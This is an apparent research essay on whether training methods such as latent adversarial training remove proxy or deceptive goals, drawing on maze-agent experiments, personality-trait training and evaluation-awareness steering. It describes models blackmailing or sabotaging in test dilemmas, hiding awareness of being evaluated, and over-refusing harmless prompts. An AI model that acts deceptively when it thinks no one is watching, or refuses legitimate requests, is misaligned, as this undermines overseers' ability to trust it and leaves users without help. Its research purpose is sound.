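Experimenters had to move the cheese out of the corner to tell whether the mouse was seeking the cheese or the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use this observation to define two kinds of maze. In a non-distinguishing maze, every best way of pursuing the proxy goal is also a best way of pursuing the true goal, so training there cannot penalise the proxy. In a distinguishing maze, a mouse can pursue the proxy goal perfectly and still do badly on the true goal.

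The experiments use three environments on small grids. In the first, the proxy goal is to reach the top left corner, where the cheese usually is. In the second, the cheese usually sits on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. In the third, the mouse earns reward by opening chests, each of which uses up a key. Most training mazes have 3 keys and 10 chests, so it makes sense to collect every key. The mazes that distinguish the two goals have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that values keys for their own sake wastes time collecting more than it can use.

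Ordinary training draws mazes at random from a fixed mix and maximises the average return (the total reward, with later rewards counting slightly less). Rare distinguishing mazes barely affect that average. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and one maze in 1,000 is distinguishing, a mouse that fails all of them lowers its average by at most 0.001. Training that stops within 0.001 of the best possible average could therefore leave the proxy goal in place.

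The alternative that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested is called minimax regret. Regret is defined for each maze as

regret = best possible return − actual return.

An adversary selects mazes with high regret, which is the best possible return minus the mouse's actual return, and the mouse trains on them. If the cheese is ten steps away and the mouse ignores it, the best possible return is about 0.99 and the actual return is 0, so the regret is about 0.99. If walls cut off the cheese, both returns are 0 and so is the regret. An adversary that minimised the return could choose this impossible maze, from which the mouse would learn nothing. A LAT adversary has the same problem because it maximises the loss without subtracting the best possible model's loss, so only the limits on its perturbations keep it from making the task impossible.

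The paper proves that if a mouse's worst-case regret is close to the lowest achievable, its average return is close to the best possible on any mix of the available mazes. Developers don't need to know the proxy goal for this to work. But the adversary must be able to choose mazes that distinguish the proxy goal from the intended one, and the reward must be correct in those mazes.

In the experiments, the share of distinguishing mazes ranged from one in 100,000 to one in ten. Other runs used only distinguishing mazes or none at all. One regret-based method, prioritized level replay, stores the mazes with the highest estimated regret and trains on them again. Another, ACCEL, also makes random edits to the stored mazes, such as adding a wall. Both methods ran with two estimates of the best possible return. The exact estimate came from solving the maze, and the rougher one was the highest return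 the mouse had achieved in that maze.

Ordinary training produced mice that pursued the proxy goal until mazes that distinguish it from the intended goal made up about 10% of the mix in the corner and key environments, and about 1% in the dish environment. In the corner environment, every regret-based method succeeded when these mazes made up 1% of the mix. ACCEL with the exact estimate trained mice that avoided the proxy goal in all three environments, even when only one maze in 100,000 distinguished the two goals.

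When the mix contained no distinguishing mazes, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create some, for example by moving the cheese. With the rougher estimate, ACCEL also did worse than ordinary training in the key environment. The mouse had rarely earned a high return in the distinguishing mazes, so the estimate of what return was possible there was unreliable.

A low return in a distinguishing maze could mean that the mouse pursued the proxy goal or that it got lost. To find out which, Abdel Sadek and colleagues scored the mice on 256 distinguishing mazes using a reward never used in training, such as a point for reaching the corner or taking the dish. In the key environment, they recorded the average number of keys the mouse carried. This proxy return was high where the true return was low, so the mice had kept their skills and used them for the wrong goal.

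Another test used 122 mazes that differed only in where the cheese was. Some mice did well in most of these mazes but had "blind spots", cheese positions where they failed to get the cheese. A partly suppressed corner goal could produce blind spots, but so could ordinary gaps in skill. Measuring proxy return in the mazes where the mice failed would help distinguish the two explanations.

These experiments did not include LAT. LAT would not steer the mouse away from the corner if the cheese were there in every training maze, so an informative experiment would put the cheese elsewhere in one training maze in 1,000. It would then compare LAT with random perturbations of the same length and with no perturbations. If only LAT lowered the proxy return in new mazes, its perturbations must have helped the mouse learn more from the rare examples.

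Such a test is harder to build for a deceptive language model. Its goal and the intended one lead to different actions mainly when it could misbehave successfully, and developers can't safely put it in that position. They have to simulate the opportunity, and the model may recognise that it is simulated.

### Training on personality traits and testing on harm

A model that has only learned to resist particular perturbations should improve little in situations with no obvious connection to its training data. Two experiments, run by overlapping groups of researchers, test this by applying LAT to statements from personality questionnaires, then measuring how often the model complies with harmful requests.

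*Latent Personality Alignment* trained models to agree with 45 statements that expressed traits such as cooperation and rule-following, and to disagree with 21 that expressed traits such as malice. An adversary perturbed the hidden states to push the models towards the opposite answer. None of the 66 statements described a harmful request.

After this training, Llama-3-8B complied with 5% of direct harmful requests, down from 17%. An attack called TAP, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, succeeded 6% of the time instead of 26%. Across six other collections of harmful requests, the average rate of wrong responses fell from 6.9% to 2.6%. The training had much less effect on Llama-2-7B, which still complied with 3% of direct requests. The success rate of an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to the prompt fell only from 40% to 34%.

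In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B only to disagree with statements of undesirable traits, such as "I insult people". The attack success rate fell to nearly zero for direct requests and five kinds of jailbreak. They repeated the training on Mistral-7B, which had received much less safety training. Its compliance with direct requests fell from 79% to 33%, and the success rate of the optimised-string attack from 78% to 3%. So the method doesn't depend on the model already refusing most harmful requests.

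The training might still have made the models more reluctant to answer anything that looks dangerous. Both papers checked this with 1,000 harmless prompts written to look harmful.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 53% |
| Qwen3-8B, LAT on traits | 66% |
| Qwen3-8B, LAT on harmful requests | 99% |
| *Latent Personality Alignment*, LAT on traits | 97.3% |
| *Latent Personality Alignment*, LAT on harmful requests | 99.6% |

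A model that refuses 97.3% of these harmless prompts has not learned to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Much of the apparent transfer in *Latent Personality Alignment* could therefore be a general tendency to refuse. The results for Qwen3-8B are better evidence of transfer, because its refusals of harmless prompts rose by only 13 percentage points.

In *Latent Personality Alignment*, the TAP attack succeeded 38% of the time against a model trained with the desired answers reversed, more often than against the original model. This suggests that the content of the traits mattered. But Merzouk and colleagues found that training with reversed answers, randomly shuffled answers or irrelevant traits such as artistic interests could also reduce harmful compliance to 5% or less. These versions lost much more general ability than the main version, which scored at least 19% better on a short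 test of general knowledge at that level of compliance.

Training a model to agree that it insults people should not make it kinder. The model trained on the reversed traits may have complied with harmful requests less often because the training damaged it, since a damaged model is also worse at giving harmful instructions. So in these experiments, the content of the traits affected how much ability the model lost, but harmful compliance could fall even when the traits were reversed.

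It is also unclear how much the perturbations contributed. Neither paper describes a control trained on the same statements without perturbations. When Merzouk and colleagues increased the perturbation budget, harmful compliance fell, but much less beyond a length of 1. Their main experiments used 6. This suggests that the perturbations helped, but larger perturbations also produce larger losses and may change the weights more. A better comparison would include ordinary fine-tuning and random perturbations, and would match the resulting models by how far their weights moved.

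In the main version, the correct answer to every training statement was the same sentence, so the model could succeed by disagreeing with everything. This probably doesn't fully explain the drop in harmful compliance, because versions that also trained the model to agree with good traits produced a similar drop. Merzouk and colleagues suggest comparing the direction the model learned for disagreement with its refusal direction. If the two match, training probably strengthened an existing refusal mechanism, which is closer to a raised threshold than to a new goal.

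A real change in the model's character should also affect behaviour unrelated to refusing. For instance, a more conscientious model should finish tedious work properly when nobody is likely to check it. Asking the model about its traits would not be enough, since Merzouk and colleagues cite work by Taubenfeld and colleagues showing that models' self-reported traits often fail to predict their behaviour.

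### Reasons carried over better than examples

Good behaviour may carry over to new situations because of what the training data teaches, whether or not training perturbs hidden states. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of training data without using LAT, and tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

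| Additional training data | Amount of text | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

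In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only discusses it, whereas in the tests the model has to act. Yet 3 million tokens of advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas. Much of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

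The two datasets that reduced misbehaviour to about 1% had different effects on a separate automated assessment of many kinds of misbehaviour. The model trained on advice did best, while training on test-like dilemmas brought no improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on test-like dilemmas, almost never used blackmail in the original test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Anyone who looked only at the test scores would have missed this difference, and the same could happen with scores for robustness to perturbations.

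In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. The improvements from constitution documents also persisted through later reinforcement learning. These results are stronger evidence of a broad change than success on practised examples, but some of the good behaviour still depended on the name "Claude". Before the new training, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved better when the AI in the scenario was called Claude. Even after training on the constitution, models gave different answers about what "Claude" thinks and what "you" think.

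Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show more directly that examples do not always determine a model's values. They trained models on documents about their intended behaviour before fine-tuning them on examples. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on first. The examples were compatible with both sets of values, just as a maze with cheese in the corner is compatible with both of the mouse's possible goals.

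Lindsey (2026), an Anthropic researcher, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report more encouraging results. They had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But each method targeted a known problem that researchers could already measure. These results are compatible with the earlier finding because reducing several forms of a known problem is easier than changing a model's character, which affects its behaviour everywhere.

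Experimenters could also test whether robustness from LAT transfers to new kinds of perturbation. *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing LAT adversaries provoke much the same harmful behaviour each time because they aim for a fixed harmful answer or remove a single refusal direction. Its adversary instead learns several directions at an early layer that cause large and varied changes at a later layer.

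The score for a set of changes is the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the matrix whose columns are those changes. Two changes of length 1 score √2 ≈ 1.41 if they are identical and 2 if they are at right angles, so the adversary scores higher by finding directions with different effects.

Training against more varied perturbations leaves fewer ways for a bad mechanism to survive. To find evidence of what training did, experimenters should hold out some perturbation directions and test the model on them afterwards. A model that had lost the mechanism should withstand those too, but one that had only learned to resist the training directions might fail.

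### Changing what the model believes about being tested

A deceptive model behaves well while it thinks its developers may be testing it. If experimenters could suppress that belief, they might see what the model would do after release.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to do this with a steering vector. The vector comes from the average difference between a model's activations on prompts that say it is talking to a real user and prompts that say it is talking to an evaluator. Donnelly and colleagues settled on six layers between 20 and 40 of Qwen3.5-27B, and at each one they added the steering vector, scaled to 12% of the length of the residual stream vector.

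Hua and colleagues had already shown that such steering can affect behaviour that depends on test awareness. They trained a model to write type hints (notes in Python code about the kind of data a variable holds) only when it was being evaluated. Steering the model towards deployment reduced this behaviour. However, they had built in the dependence themselves, so they knew what to look for.

Results for models without a planted dependence are mixed. According to Donnelly and colleagues, Abdelnabi and Salem found that steering test awareness changed safety-related behaviour, but that the size and direction of the change varied between models. Schoen and colleagues edited models' written reasoning and found that adding or removing statements about being tested changed how often the models acted covertly. When Knecht and colleagues made similar edits to open reasoning models, the answers changed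 little or not at all.

If a steered model still behaves well, the steering may have failed to remove its awareness of being evaluated. Experimenters can't rule this out by reading the model's reasoning, because a model may recognize an evaluation without mentioning it. The UK AI Security Institute asked two Claude models after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation. Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Yet Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated unprompted only 2.3% of the time, while Opus 4.5 did so 11.0% of the time.

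Donnelly and colleagues tested whether tools that examine activations could do better. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it believed it was being evaluated, without discussing this in its reasoning. On one set of harmful requests, the symbol appeared in 5.0% of answers normally and in 94.3% when the researchers stated in the prompt that the conversation was an evaluation. They could therefore use the symbol to label each answer.

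The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared, using ten simple classifiers, 22 measures based on a tool that translates hidden states into likely words, and a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. None of these methods worked reliably. The researchers had built them on the original model, which had not learned what the symbol meant. Developers would likewise have to study a real model without knowing its private signals.

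Good behaviour under steering is weaker evidence about a model's goal than bad behaviour. If a model misbehaves when experimenters steer it towards thinking it is deployed, but not when they steer it equally far in random directions, its good behaviour without steering probably depends on thinking that it is being tested. If it behaves well when steered towards deployment, it may have the intended goal, or the steering may have been too weak or missed the relevant representation. The model may also have recognised the steering, as some models can learn to do.

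Training a model to pass this test would make a pass less informative. To illustrate, suppose a model with the intended goal always passes, while a model with a surviving bad goal passes 10% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds in favour of the intended goal by

1/0.1 = 10.

If developers train on the test until a model with a bad goal would pass 90% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds that the model has the intended goal by only 1/0.9 ≈ 1.1, assuming a model with that goal always passes. Kutasov and colleagues similarly warn that training on test-like dilemmas can "reduce our ability to detect misalignment" without making the model much safer in general.

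Developers who use LAT may weaken the test without intending to. During training, the adversary can push hidden states in the direction that represents deployment, and the model learns to behave well in those states. Developers could prevent this by removing that direction from each perturbation, with the same subtraction that Abbas and colleagues used to remove the refusal direction. They could then use the direction for testing after training. But LAT would no longer train the model against changes in that direction, which may matter a great deal.

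### Redirecting behaviour by changing a goal

The most direct evidence would come from finding the model's internal representation of its goal, changing that representation, and seeing the model pursue something else. The model should use its usual skills to reach the new target. For example, a mouse that plans a route around several walls to a new destination provides better evidence than one that only turns left.

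Mini and colleagues came closest to finding such evidence when they redirected a maze agent by raising an activation that tracked the cheese. But such activations were only part of what drove the agent, since it still sometimes went to the corner. To show that later training had changed the agent's goal, experimenters would also have to find what drew it to the corner and test both mechanisms before and after that training.

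Evidence from language models is less complete. Arghal and colleagues decoded a goal's location from a model's activations, which is weaker evidence than redirecting the model would be. Changing the refusal direction alters behaviour, but refusal is only one kind of behaviour, and many different goals could produce it.

A model's persona affects a wider range of behaviour, which makes it more like a goal. Merzouk and colleagues report that Lu and colleagues found an activation direction that represents a language model's usual assistant persona. Limiting how far the model could drift along this direction roughly halved the success rate of jailbreaks that use a different persona, but more than 10% still succeeded. This suggests that the direction influences harmful compliance but doesn't fully control it.

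Anthropic's interpretability team once aimed mainly to explain a large model's mechanisms fully. Lindsey writes that the team has moved over the past year towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model does not mention and finding its causes. That work could show what a model was considering when it misbehaved in a particular case, which would be useful even without a complete account of its goals.

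The environment with cheese on a dish would be a good place to try the full test on LAT. Experimenters could train a mouse to seek the dish, find the activations that make it do so, and then apply LAT in mazes where the cheese and the dish are apart. They would then activate the dish representation at increasing strengths. If training had removed the dish goal, the mouse should ignore the activation at every strength. If training had only raised the threshold for triggering the goal, the mouse should seek the dish again once the activation was strong enough. If training had only concealed the goal, the mouse might ignore the activations they had found but still run to a real dish in some mazes.

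Researchers would also need to show that the mouse now seeks cheese. Artificially activating its cheese representation might not show this, because that is a hidden-state perturbation, and LAT trains the mouse not to be misled by those. A mouse with the intended goal might therefore ignore the false cheese, just as a mouse that doesn't care about cheese would. Researchers could instead copy the whole hidden state from a maze where the cheese is somewhere else. A mouse that seeks cheese should then head for that location.
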